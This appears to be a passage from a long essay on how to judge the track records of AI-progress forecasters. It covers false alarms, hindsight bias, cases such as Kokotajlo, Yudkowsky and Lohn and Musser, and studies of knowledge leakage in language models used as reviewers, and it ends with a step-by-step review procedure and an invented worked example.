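| Overreacting, same weak evidence | 14 | 64 | 1.00 |
| Careful, strong evidence | 14 | 4 | 0.09 |

The overreacting forecaster and the expert each call 14 of the 23, so a reviewer who looked only at their successes couldn't tell them apart. The careful forecaster with weak evidence calls one and would look useless to that reviewer, although her average squared error is half that of the overreacting forecaster.

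The result therefore holds only when extreme outcomes are rare, most forecasters have weak evidence, and forecasters differ more in how strongly they react to evidence than in how good their evidence is. If a crowd contains many experts with strong evidence and few people who overreact, correctly predicting an extreme outcome is a good sign about a forecaster's judgment.

Denrell went too far when he said in the interview that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. Whether they do depends on these conditions. He did recognise that luck matters more in some fields than in others. He said that nobody wins an Olympic sprint by luck, but unskilled traders sometimes become rich. He also thought Nate Silver, who had correctly predicted all 50 states in the last American presidential election before the interview, seemed to be a good forecaster. Silver's predictions were similar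 to other people's but more precise.

### Judging forecasters only after a surprise

People tend to look up old forecasts after something surprising has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used a simulation to show how badly this can mislead. Each outcome was the sum of a part that forecasters could know and an unknowable part with twice the variance. The best possible forecaster predicted the knowable part, while an "extremist" with the same knowledge added 2.5 to every forecast.

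Across 10,000 cases, the best forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But among outcomes above 1.64, roughly the highest 5%, the best forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16. Anyone who compared them only after extreme events would have preferred the extremist, who was deliberately wrong.

This gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because they face no penalty for false alarms if nobody checks predictions of a crisis until a crisis comes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted. For example, a reviewer would collect every event that a forecaster gave about a 30% chance and check whether about 30% of them happened. In the simulation, this would expose the extremist at once, because outcomes would average 2.5 below her forecasts in every group.

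*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* compares an AI model with a physics-based one on occasions when both had predicted a record, whether or not the record occurred. A reviewer could judge someone who forecasts AI progress in the same way, by collecting all of her predictions of unusually fast progress instead of starting from a surprising result and searching for someone who predicted it.

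Keohane tried to look at a fuller record for Nouriel Roubini, an economist who became famous for predicting the 2008 recession. Roubini later predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, but it ended the year just under $80. He also expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600 that year, but it closed above 1,115. These are serious misses, but Keohane chose them to make a point. Without a count of Roubini's other forecasts, we can't tell much about his error rate from these misses or about his skill from the recession forecast.

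### Counting false alarms

Suppose that 90% of forecasters are careful and 10% are bold. Careful forecasters call an extreme outcome 5% of the time when it is coming and 0.5% of the time when it isn't. Bold forecasters call it 50% of the time when it is coming and 40% of the time when it isn't. Someone then makes one correct extreme call:

careful and correct: 90% × 5% = 4.5%

bold and correct: 10% × 50% = 5.0%

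probability that the caller is careful = 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 5.0) = 47%

Her correct call has reduced the probability that she is careful from 90% to 47%. This matters because careful forecasters' warnings are much more reliable. If extreme outcomes occur one time in 20, a careful forecaster's warning is right about 34% of the time, compared with only 6% for a bold forecaster's.

Now suppose the reviewer checks five ordinary questions, on which nothing extreme happened, and finds that she raised no false alarm. A careful forecaster has a 97.5% chance of this (0.995^5), but a bold one has only a 7.8% chance (0.6^5):

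(4.5 × 0.975) ÷ (4.5 × 0.975 + 5.0 × 0.078) = 92%

If she had instead raised one false alarm in the five, the probability would be 8%. The reviewer can learn much more about her from the ordinary questions than from her famous success.

The reviewer also has to count the questions on which the forecaster stayed quiet. On an ordinary question, a bold forecaster is 80 times as likely as a careful one to raise a false alarm (40% versus 0.5%), while a careful forecaster is 1.7 times as likely to stay quiet (99.5% versus 60%). About nine quiet questions therefore offset one false alarm. Even a long list of failed predictions can't establish that a forecaster is bold unless the reviewer knows how many questions she considered.

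These figures again assume that the questions are independent.

### Is AI progress different?

A defender of the successful dissenters might argue that Denrell and Fang's result doesn't apply to AI, because AI progress is a persistent trend and not a series of rare events. If language models were improving faster than most people thought, a dissenter who estimated the rate correctly would be right about one benchmark after another, and her forecasts would look extreme only to people who had underestimated it.

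Results far above the crowd's forecasts were not rare on language benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. The MATH results, for example, kept exceeding the original Hypermind forecasts, so a forecast well above the consensus was not a sign of overreaction.

But a persistent trend also makes it easier to be right repeatedly without understanding why. Suppose that 20 of the 200 forecasters always predict faster progress than the consensus, whatever the evidence, and that two others have a correct model. If progress on ten benchmarks in a row is faster than the consensus predicted, all 22 will have perfect records, so a forecaster with a perfect record has only a 9% chance of having the correct model. A long run of questions would eliminate most of the lucky forecasters if the outcomes were independent, but it eliminates none of them while the trend continues.

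A reviewer can tell these groups apart only by looking at questions where "faster" was the wrong answer. For example, adversarial robustness improved less than Steinhardt's forecasters expected, graphics chips' performance per dollar fell far short of the Metaculus crowd's median, and scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. Someone who understood the trend should have expected at least some of these exceptions.

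How close a forecast comes to the result also matters, but people often overlook it. Naborn (2024) found that people prefer sports forecasters who pick the winner, even over those who come closer to the final score. In a simulation using forecasts of American football games, the winner-pickers were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner. If an AI forecaster says 80% when the consensus is 40% and the result is 45%, she is on the right side of the consensus but misses by 35 points, while the consensus misses by 5.

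Dissenters who predict faster progress than the consensus also lose their advantage once the consensus catches up. In the survey of forecasts for 2025, the median was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, so a dissenter who still expected much faster progress would have overestimated progress on both.

### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

Kokotajlo's best-known success is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI that he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He went through it with an interviewer in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The second column below gives their account of what happened.

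| Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In 2023, AI revenue covers training costs of more than $100 million | Correct |
| In 2024, the United States and China fight over chip restrictions | This began in 2022 |
| In 2024, the chip shortage eases | It got worse, and new factories ran late |
| In 2024, nobody trains substantially bigger models | Companies trained some |
| From 2024, AI propaganda spreads, and by 2026 political groups use separate technology | Much less of this than he expected |
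| In 2025, models improve by running longer before they answer | Correct |
| In 2025, training on games such as Diplomacy produces capable agents | Agents arrived, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research |
| In 2026, AI assistants become widely useful | Correct |
| In 2026, hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Billions do |

He got more than the dates right about language models. He started from models that predict text and reasoned that people would next train them to write text, then to write "notes to self" while working on a problem, and then to work in groups that check one another. He called these groups bureaucracies, and developers now build very similar systems of agents. Anyone could have followed this reasoning in 2021, so it is much better evidence of foresight than a correct date.

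He was wrong about how agents would arrive. He expected developers to merge language models with the game-playing systems of the 2010s, and he now calls his choice of Diplomacy "totally wrong". If a dissenter must identify the mechanism as well as the result, he was right about longer reasoning but only partly right about agents.

His errors went in both directions, which suggests that he doesn't simply expect everything to happen quickly. He predicted chip factories and propaganda too early and chip restrictions too late, and he underestimated how many people would use chatbots. He also said that AI would not add to GDP growth by 2026 and did not expect self-driving cars, so he was probably not just predicting every extreme outcome.

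Nobody can properly score the predictions that Collier calls "frighteningly accurate". The scenario gave no probabilities, and Kokotajlo said his forecasts about chip factories were too vague to show how wrong he had been. Its graders were Kokotajlo, who wrote it, and an interviewer who already thought it impressive. Many of the successes also depended on the same thing, which was that language models kept improving. Kokotajlo said he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

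Luck is still a poor explanation for the scenario's overall accuracy. He remarked that people rarely write such detailed stories about the future, so this probably isn't the best of 200 attempts. A story with many parts is also less likely to come true by chance than a prediction of a single date. The scenario is good evidence that he understood where language models and the business around them were going, but much weaker evidence about his judgement of politics or manufacturing.

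His later record is mixed. Progress was slower than AI 2027 predicted for 2025 but faster than his August 2026 settings implied. When Collier asked how much the 2021 scenario should raise her trust in AI 2027, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He explained that AI 2027 extended fewer years into the future but included more technological changes, such as completely new AI designs and an intelligence explosion.

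### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In 2022, people who follow AI risk debated whether Yudkowsky's record justified trusting his forecasts. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued that people should be wary of deferring to him. Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team could build AGI before 2010. He had also been confident that AI would advance in a sudden, localised jump without needing much computation.

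The first two are clear false alarms. The third is harder to grade because, although companies have needed enormous amounts of computation so far, Yudkowsky could reply that the jump may still come. All of these forecasts were about events far outside ordinary expectations, which bold forecasters predict too often.

Garfinkel's examples were not a random sample. A few years before writing his post, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists and had come away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. He acknowledged in a comment that this process affects how representative his examples are, and that his post had not described it. He later wrote that he would either drop his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. Nobody has counted the extreme outcomes that Yudkowsky considered and rejected, so nobody can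 calculate his false-alarm rate.

The pseudonymous writer Jotto999 questioned whether Yudkowsky had a forecasting record at all. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* requires a forecaster to register unambiguous predictions in advance, with probabilities, and to make enough of them to rule out a fluke or favourable selection. Jotto999 accused Yudkowsky of implying that he had an excellent record without meeting these requirements. One example was his description of Metaculus forecasters as "excruciatingly predictable" on a question about weak AGI.

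Yudkowsky's complaint about Metaculus could be serious, because if anyone can tell that a crowd will soon move its date earlier, the crowd should already have moved it. But to show that he could tell, Yudkowsky would have needed to announce the direction of many revisions in advance and count how often he was right, not just remember the ones that went his way. Even a good record wouldn't show that his own view of the date is correct, since a revision is only a change of opinion.

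Some readers denied that Yudkowsky had claimed a record in Jotto999's sense. They also objected that critics had ruled out informal evidence and then used it to call his record poor. This objection is fair, because if his informal successes don't count when nobody can score them, his informal failures can't be used to calculate an error rate either. Those failures can still show that he has sometimes been very confident and wrong, which is a reason to discount his confidence.

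Readers also disagreed about how to apply that discount. Some would give more weight to cautious people with better-calibrated odds. Others would correct Yudkowsky's odds for overconfidence and take the corrected view seriously, because he has had more original ideas. Both can be reasonable. Someone who needs a probability should care most about calibration, while someone deciding which arguments to study might accept a high rate of false alarms to find a few good ideas.

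Yudkowsky's disagreement with Christiano about the Mathematical Olympiad is one of the few cases that come close to meeting Jotto999's standard. But the outcome favoured Yudkowsky by only 2 to 1, and the standard requires more forecasts than a single question provides.

### Dissenters who expected slower progress

Kokotajlo told Collier that "sensible moderates" have repeatedly been wrong about AI over the past decade. He acknowledged that some people were too optimistic, including Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who had expected AGI by now. But he considered them a small minority compared with those who dismissed AGI as science fiction. He may be right, but he was relying on his impression of the field, and people who dismiss AGI are not moderates. A fair count would include everyone who gave an early date that has passed, such as Moravec.

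It would also include people who predicted a slowdown. The computation used by record-setting models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or about 11.5x a year. *AI and Compute* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made a careful case that costs, chip supply and engineering difficulties would make this pace impossible to sustain.

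The dissenters were right about how fast training computation would grow. The comparison of Cotra's inputs with later data put growth at 3.6x a year, or a doubling every six and a half months. Over four years, that rate gives about 170-fold growth, while 11.5x a year would have given more than 17,000-fold. They also named mechanisms that anyone could have checked in 2022, so they were probably right for the right reasons.

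The paper concluded that AI could not rely exclusively on more computation over the following decade. That has held up too, since algorithms have improved quickly and models now gain from running longer before they answer. But the word "exclusively" makes the claim easy to satisfy. Anyone who took the paper to mean that AI would soon stall was wrong within months, when Minerva set its MATH record.

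Lohn and Musser disputed only an exceptionally fast trend. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also expected slower growth in training, but their forecasts of its cost were far too low.

Expecting slower progress than forecast would have been more accurate than most of the notable individual predictions about 2025 and AI 2027's scenario for that year, but less accurate than the crowd forecasts for MATH and MMLU.

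Someone who announced every year from 2021 to 2025 that language models were about to stop improving would have raised five false alarms. If progress stalls in 2027, she will be able to point to a dated prediction of it, and people who remember only that prediction may credit her with foresight.

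## How to review a miss fairly

To judge a missed forecast, a reviewer must work out what a competent person would have thought on the forecast date, usually while knowing what happened next. One approach is to keep the outcome from the reviewer, and the other is to try to correct the judgement of a reviewer who already knows it. Most of the evidence on both comes from experiments in which people judged short stories or case histories, so it applies to AI forecasts only by analogy.

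### Written reasons and a frozen evidence file

The easiest safeguard is a dated record of the forecaster's range, the probability she assigned to it, and her reasons. Nobody then has to rely on memory, and a reviewer can check the reasons separately from the number, as Steinhardt did with his second forecast for MATH.

The reviewer also needs a frozen evidence file containing only the papers, data and rival forecasts available on the forecast date. The forecaster can save one when she publishes. If she didn't, somebody has to reconstruct it, and anyone who knows the outcome will tend to pick the warnings that came true. That person should therefore set a selection rule before reading anything, such as "every paper on training costs from the previous two years, plus everything the forecaster cited", and keep everything that fits it, including the papers that turned out to be wrong.

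Charts in the file should stop at the forecast date. *Complexity in simulation-based education* reports that watching a video of past events increases hindsight bias, possibly because the video makes the outcome easier to explain. A chart of training costs that runs to the present might have a similar effect.

### Reviewers who do not know the outcome

Hindsight can't affect a reviewer who doesn't know how the forecast turned out. Many hindsight experiments include a comparison group of people who don't know the outcome, and their answers can lead to a different verdict, as they did when Kamin and Rachlinski asked people about flood precautions. But people who don't know the outcome don't necessarily judge well, and a panel of them could make the same mistake as the forecaster.

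It is hard to find suitable reviewers in AI because almost everyone competent to read the 2020 literature on training costs knows what happened to those costs afterwards. An organiser could recruit economists who study costs in other industries and would know less about AI, or ask AI specialists about inputs so obscure that few of them know the result.

If an organisation commissions reviews only after misses, reviewers can also tell that a forecast missed from being asked to review it. The organiser should therefore include forecasts that came true, without telling reviewers which ones they are.

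Reviewing hits also shows whether a fault explains the misses. Suppose five of a forecaster's 20 published ranges missed, and three of those five relied on outdated data. If nine of the 15 successful ranges did too, the fault was equally common in both groups, at 60%, so it probably had little to do with which ranges missed. The argument for treating hits and misses alike rests more on this kind of arithmetic than on experiments. Forecasters are unlikely to review their hits this way unprompted, since Tetlock's experts seldom volunteered that a success had nearly been a failure.

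### Explaining how the opposite could have happened

People who already know the outcome may reduce their hindsight bias by trying to explain a result that didn't occur. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to judge the results of scientific studies, and the bias was weaker among those who considered how they would have explained the opposite result. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and told them which of three diagnoses was supposedly correct. Fewer of them showed the bias if they had to write down a reason for each possible diagnosis. This second result is encouraging for AI forecasting because the neuropsychologists were professionals judging a case in their own field.

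The alternative outcome a reviewer considers doesn't have to be the opposite of what happened. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites Hirt and Markman's finding that considering any other outcome helped about as much as considering the opposite, though it adds that there is little evidence the technique improves doctors' reasoning. A reviewer should probably stop at two or three alternatives, since someone who struggles to think of ten may conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable.

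The technique may be of limited use for forecasts if it works by moving estimates towards the middle. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, people who consider an alternative may split the difference between the two outcomes, or feel less certain and choose a middling answer. That helps if hindsight has pushed an estimate from 50% to 70%. But missed outcomes often looked unlikely beforehand. If a sound estimate was 5% and hindsight has raised it to 15%, moving it towards 50% makes it worse.

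A reviewer can avoid this by using the alternatives as a list of things to look up. If she is reviewing a surge in spending, she might explain how spending could have stalled because chips ran short or investors lost patience. She can then check how seriously people took those possibilities on the forecast date.

### Judging again as if in foresight

Salmen and colleagues, whose participants showed hindsight bias despite a warning, also tested whether people could disregard an outcome once it was no longer on the page. The participants, from undergraduate psychology courses at Heidelberg University, each judged two of four scenarios by Slovic and Fischhoff. In one, researchers treated a hurricane with a chemical, and the storm either strengthened or weakened.

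For one scenario, each participant saw the actual outcome and had to answer as if she didn't know it. She then answered again on a new page that left the outcome out, with instructions to try not to use it. For her other scenario, she made a forecast before seeing the outcome. Two weeks later, 64 of the 90 participants returned and judged the scenarios again, without being shown the outcomes. The table gives the average probability participants assigned to the actual outcome.

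| Order | First judgement | Second judgement | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome on the first page | 58.85% | 49.22% | 54.22% |
| Outcome on the second page | 49.83% | 62.79% | 63.16% |

When the outcome was removed from the page, the average answer fell from 58.85% to 49.22%, close to the 49.83% that people gave before they knew the outcome. Salmen and colleagues think that people take an outcome on the page as a hint to use it, even when the instructions tell them not to, and take its removal as a sign that a different answer is appropriate.

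The match with genuine foresight may be less impressive than it looks. The warning may have led some participants to guess that their second answer should be lower. Each scenario also had only two outcomes, so 50% was both the typical forecast and the natural answer for anyone unsure. The averages can't show whether people recovered their earlier view or just moved toward 50%. Scenarios whose actual outcome had looked only 10% likely would be a better test.

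The result would probably apply only partly to experts reviewing their own field. The students had just learned the outcome and had no stake in it, whereas an AI researcher may have known it for years and built later work on it. The follow-up suggests that time matters, because people tended to repeat their last judgement. Those who had last answered with the outcome shown still gave 63% two weeks later, when it was no longer shown.

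Meguerdichian, Trottier and colleagues (2024), in *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, warn that instructors who repeatedly run the same simulated medical emergency may judge trainees too harshly because they know how the case ends. This is an opinion based on experience, without measurements, but an AI specialist who has read a dozen accounts of a famous miss may judge the forecaster too harshly for much the same reason.

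Participants were also poor at telling whether the outcome had influenced them. Their ratings of how far each answer resembled foresight or hindsight didn't match the changes in their answers. In the follow-up, the participants who were surest of their memory showed the largest bias. They gave an average of 43% for scenarios they had never seen, about 11 points more for those they recognised, and about 25 points more when they claimed to remember their earlier answers exactly. People who remember their answers well may also remember the outcome well, so confidence may not be the cause of the bias. The finding is still a good reason to trust a written record over a confident recollection.

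The method takes almost no effort, so reviewers may as well use it. They should remove the outcome from their materials and write down an estimate before anyone discusses the miss, because they may hold on to the last figure they settle on.

### Telling language models to forget

A language model is trained on text up to a certain date, known as its knowledge cutoff. A model whose cutoff falls before an outcome would be a useful reviewer because its training text can't reveal that outcome, but the models of 2020 were too weak to assess a technical forecast. One shortcut is to tell a capable modern model to ignore all information from after the forecast date.

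In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could ignore what they had learned after a set date. They gave the models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably seen the answers. The rest resolved after every cutoff. If the models could ignore their later knowledge, they should have forecast both groups equally well.

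The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models are trained on much more text about elections than about company figures.

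Human forecasters on Metaculus found the later questions only slightly harder, scoring 0.232 on the earlier ones and 0.243 on the later ones, so difficulty alone may not explain why the models' average went from 0.11 to 0.24. But the models also had to pretend it was January 2023, which meant looking further ahead for questions about 2025 than for questions about 2023. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had training data from that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, did worse at 0.204, although it was slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions whose answers neither model could know.

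Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Models trained specifically to reason had a larger gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067), even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. One model, asked for the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, suggested a starting point of 10–20% based on past wars, then answered 4%. No ceasefire came. The model may have had a good reason to go lower, but a reader can't tell from its explanation whether it did or whether it remembered the outcome.

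Human post-mortems can have the same fault. A reviewer who cites only papers from 2020 may still have used knowledge of what happened in 2024 to choose and weigh them.

A better option for forecasts made today is to store a current AI model for use in the later review. Anyone can do this because some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. In 2030, a reviewer could give a stored 2026 model the frozen evidence file and ask for its range. The model's training data would contain nothing from the years between, so the outcome couldn't affect its range unless the question or the file gave it away.

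### Old pages with new information

A model that doesn't remember an outcome can still find it online. Researchers usually try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 resolved questions. On Google, 71% of the questions returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and 41% returned a page that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

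Some site owners update their old pages. For example, a missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article was unchanged, but its "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and includes no war, a reader can tell that there was none by 2024.

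These leaks can make a forecaster look far better than it is. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.242 with clean pages (lower is better), about the same as without any search. It scored 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it away. El Lahib and colleagues chose these questions because a search had returned at least one page with the answer, so the result shows how much a leak helps when there is one, but doesn't show how much leaks improve scores on a typical test.

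A person compiling an evidence file by searching the web faces the same problem, which is worse for older questions. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. Benchmark leaderboards are an obvious risk because their owners keep adding scores. Archived copies with a capture date are safer, although El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen copies without having tested them. Ranking is also a concern because a search engine may order old pages by what people find relevant today.

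### Replaying markets from an archive

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, used a stored collection of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026 instead of live search. They took 216 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. For each question, a model could read only what people had posted before a chosen date. The researchers then compared its forecast with the outcome and with the market price on that date.

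The market price is especially useful to a reviewer because it records what bettors thought before they knew the outcome. Few AI forecasts have a matching market, but some have a matching question on Metaculus, where a reviewer can use the crowd's forecast in the same way.

Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. But it made forecasts worse on questions about which song would top the charts, because the models treated fans' excitement as evidence. A frozen archive doesn't help readers weigh what is in it, so someone reviewing an AI forecast could still mistake hype for evidence.

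Ye and colleagues also used hindsight to choose questions, keeping only those for which the archive held strong evidence for the side that won. That selection is reasonable for testing whether models can use evidence, but it would invalidate a study of foreseeability because it discards events that came with little warning. The horizons were also short. Half of the markets closed within about 23 days of the date the model had to forecast from, while many AI forecasts cover years.

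### Models trained only on old text

Another way to keep knowledge of the outcome out of a review is to use a model trained only on text written before the outcome. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and later editors' notes. They also took the wording of the answers used to teach the model to follow instructions almost entirely from the old sources, because answers written by a modern model would have introduced modern ideas.

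Information about some later events still got into the model's training data, including the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journal volumes that the library had dated by the year the series began.

Such leaks were rare, affecting at most 0.6% of the later events tested. But even the best version of the model correctly described and dated only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff. A larger model trained on text up to 1930 managed 34.5%, but it could also name the American president in 1936. A model can have a low leakage rate because it contains little information about any period, so a low rate doesn't make it a good reviewer.

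Luo and colleagues also mention families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, which would cover the AI forecasts that people now want to review. The largest has four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A version that stops at 2020 would have no training data on how the inputs to Cotra's forecast turned out, but it would probably be too small to assess her argument.

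### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tried to grade the reasons behind a forecast automatically. After each of 345 questions resolved, one AI agent collected articles about what had happened, and another used them to diagram the events leading to the outcome. The researchers graded a model's forecast on its probability, on how many of its sources were also in that collection, and on how many of the five most important events appeared in the model's own diagram.

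The grades show that models can be right without good reasons. When models drew diagrams without searching for evidence, their correct forecasts included 5.1% of the important events, barely more than the 4.7% in their incorrect ones. When they could search, correct forecasts did somewhat better than incorrect ones on events (10.8% against 8.0%) and much better on sources (62.6% against 48.0%).

However, the reference for these grades was itself made with hindsight. Human annotators checked 492 of its events and accepted 336, or 68%. They rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event. They didn't check every causal link, and Chi and colleagues warn against treating the diagrams as the truth.

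Correcting those errors would not make the reference fair. The agents used evidence up to the day each question resolved, so some of the important events may have happened after the forecast. A forecaster could match such an event only by predicting its date to within a week. The agents also knew the outcome when they decided what mattered, so a forecaster who considered something that nearly changed the result might get no credit. Part of the gap between correct and incorrect forecasts may therefore come from the grading.

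For a fairer reference, people who have read the frozen evidence file but don't know the outcome could list the considerations they think matter most. A reviewer could then compare the forecaster's reasons with that list.

### A procedure

Together, these safeguards suggest an order of work:

1. Write down the quantity, the stated range, its probability and any conditions, and check how precisely anyone can measure the observed value.
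2. Repeat the forecaster's calculation and look for mistakes that are visible without the outcome.
3. Compile a frozen evidence file from archived copies, using a rule fixed in advance.
4. Give the file, mixed with files for successful forecasts, to several reviewers who don't know the outcome. Ask each for a range, a few probabilities and reasons.
5. Find out whether the process changed during the forecast period and whether anything in the file warned of the change.
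6. Ask someone who knows the outcome to explain how a value inside the stated range could have come about, and check those explanations against the file.
7. Return a verdict of modeler error, bad luck or structural surprise, or return no verdict.

Reviewers give their estimates before any explanation of the outcome, so that nobody can adjust the estimates to fit it. The procedure takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to reserve it for the inputs that change a forecast most.

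### An invented example

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 90% range of 1.2x to 1.8x for yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs over the next three years. Spending actually grows 2.6x a year. Over the three years, that is almost 18-fold growth, while the top of her range implied less than sixfold.

The reviewer starts by checking the 2.6x figure. Companies rarely publish their training costs, but suppose that independent estimates run from 2.2x to 3.1x. All of them are above 1.8x, so the forecast missed. If the estimates had run from 1.6x to 4x, the reviewer should have stopped without a verdict, because she couldn't be sure that the forecast missed.

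She then repeats the calculation and finds a mistake. The forecaster had spending figures for five years, rising from $10 million to $70 million. Five yearly figures span only four years of growth, but she had spread the growth over five:

her central value = 7^(1/5) = 1.48x

correct central value = 7^(1/4) = 1.63x

Correcting the mistake moves the range to about 1.3x to 2.0x, which still excludes 2.6x. The forecaster would have missed even without the mistake, so it can't determine whether the miss was foreseeable.

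Five reviewers who don't know the outcome now read the evidence file. Each gives a 90% range and the probabilities that growth will exceed 1.5x, 2x, 2.5x and 3x. The organiser asks about several levels so that no single one reveals the result. A reviewer who gives clearly more than 5% to growth above 2.5x thinks the original forecast's 90% range should have extended beyond 2.5x.

| What the review finds | Verdict it supports |
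|---|---|
| The five give 8%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 25% to growth above 2.5x, mainly because the file contains plans for much larger data centres | Modeler error |
| Their ranges resemble the forecaster's, spending had occasionally jumped this much before, and nothing changed in how companies paid for training | Bad luck |
| Their ranges resemble the forecaster's, but growth rose from 1.5x in the first year to about 3.4x in the next two, after lenders began accepting chips as security for loans, which nothing in the file suggested | Structural surprise |
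| The five give 1%, 2%, 15%, 30% and 40% to growth above 2.5x | No verdict |

The panels in the first and last rows both have a median of 15%, but every reviewer in the first panel thinks the range should have been wider. In the last panel, competent reviewers disagree so much about the same file that the forecaster's narrow range may have been a reasonable reading of it.

The panel might also put the top of a sound range at 2.2x. In that case, the reviewer should report that the forecaster's range was too narrow, but that the panel's range would also have missed the outcome.

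Bad luck is believable here only if large jumps were a known part of the record, because 2.6x is so far above the forecaster's 90% range of 1.2x to 1.8x. If growth follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that range implies about a one in 500,000 chance of reaching 2.6x. A fat-tailed curve with the same range (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) makes the chance about one in 300. A reviewer can't tell from the range alone which curve the forecaster had in mind, so the forecaster should have recorded her whole distribution.

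Before calling a miss a structural surprise, the reviewer has to search the file for mentions of the new kind of loan. If two papers had discussed it and a bank had announced a trial, the change does not excuse the forecaster unless a competent reader would have had good reason to dismiss this evidence.

Someone who knows the outcome then explains how growth could have stayed near 1.5x. For example, chips might have run short, or cheaper training methods might have reduced the need to spend. If the file contains serious evidence for either, the forecaster had more reason to expect slow growth, which weakens the case for modeler error.

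Sometimes everyone the reviewer can find already knows the outcome. These informed reviewers can still support a verdict, but only if their probability estimates are far from the 5% threshold. Hindsight roughly doubled the probability that Fischhoff's students gave to one unlikely outcome, so an informed reviewer who gives 12% to growth above 2.5x might have given about 6% without it, which is too close to the threshold to support a verdict.

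The reviewer should also return no verdict if the file lacks something important, such as a confidential briefing that the forecaster based her range on. The reviewer should still publish the file and the panel's estimates, so that anyone who later obtains the missing material can finish the review.
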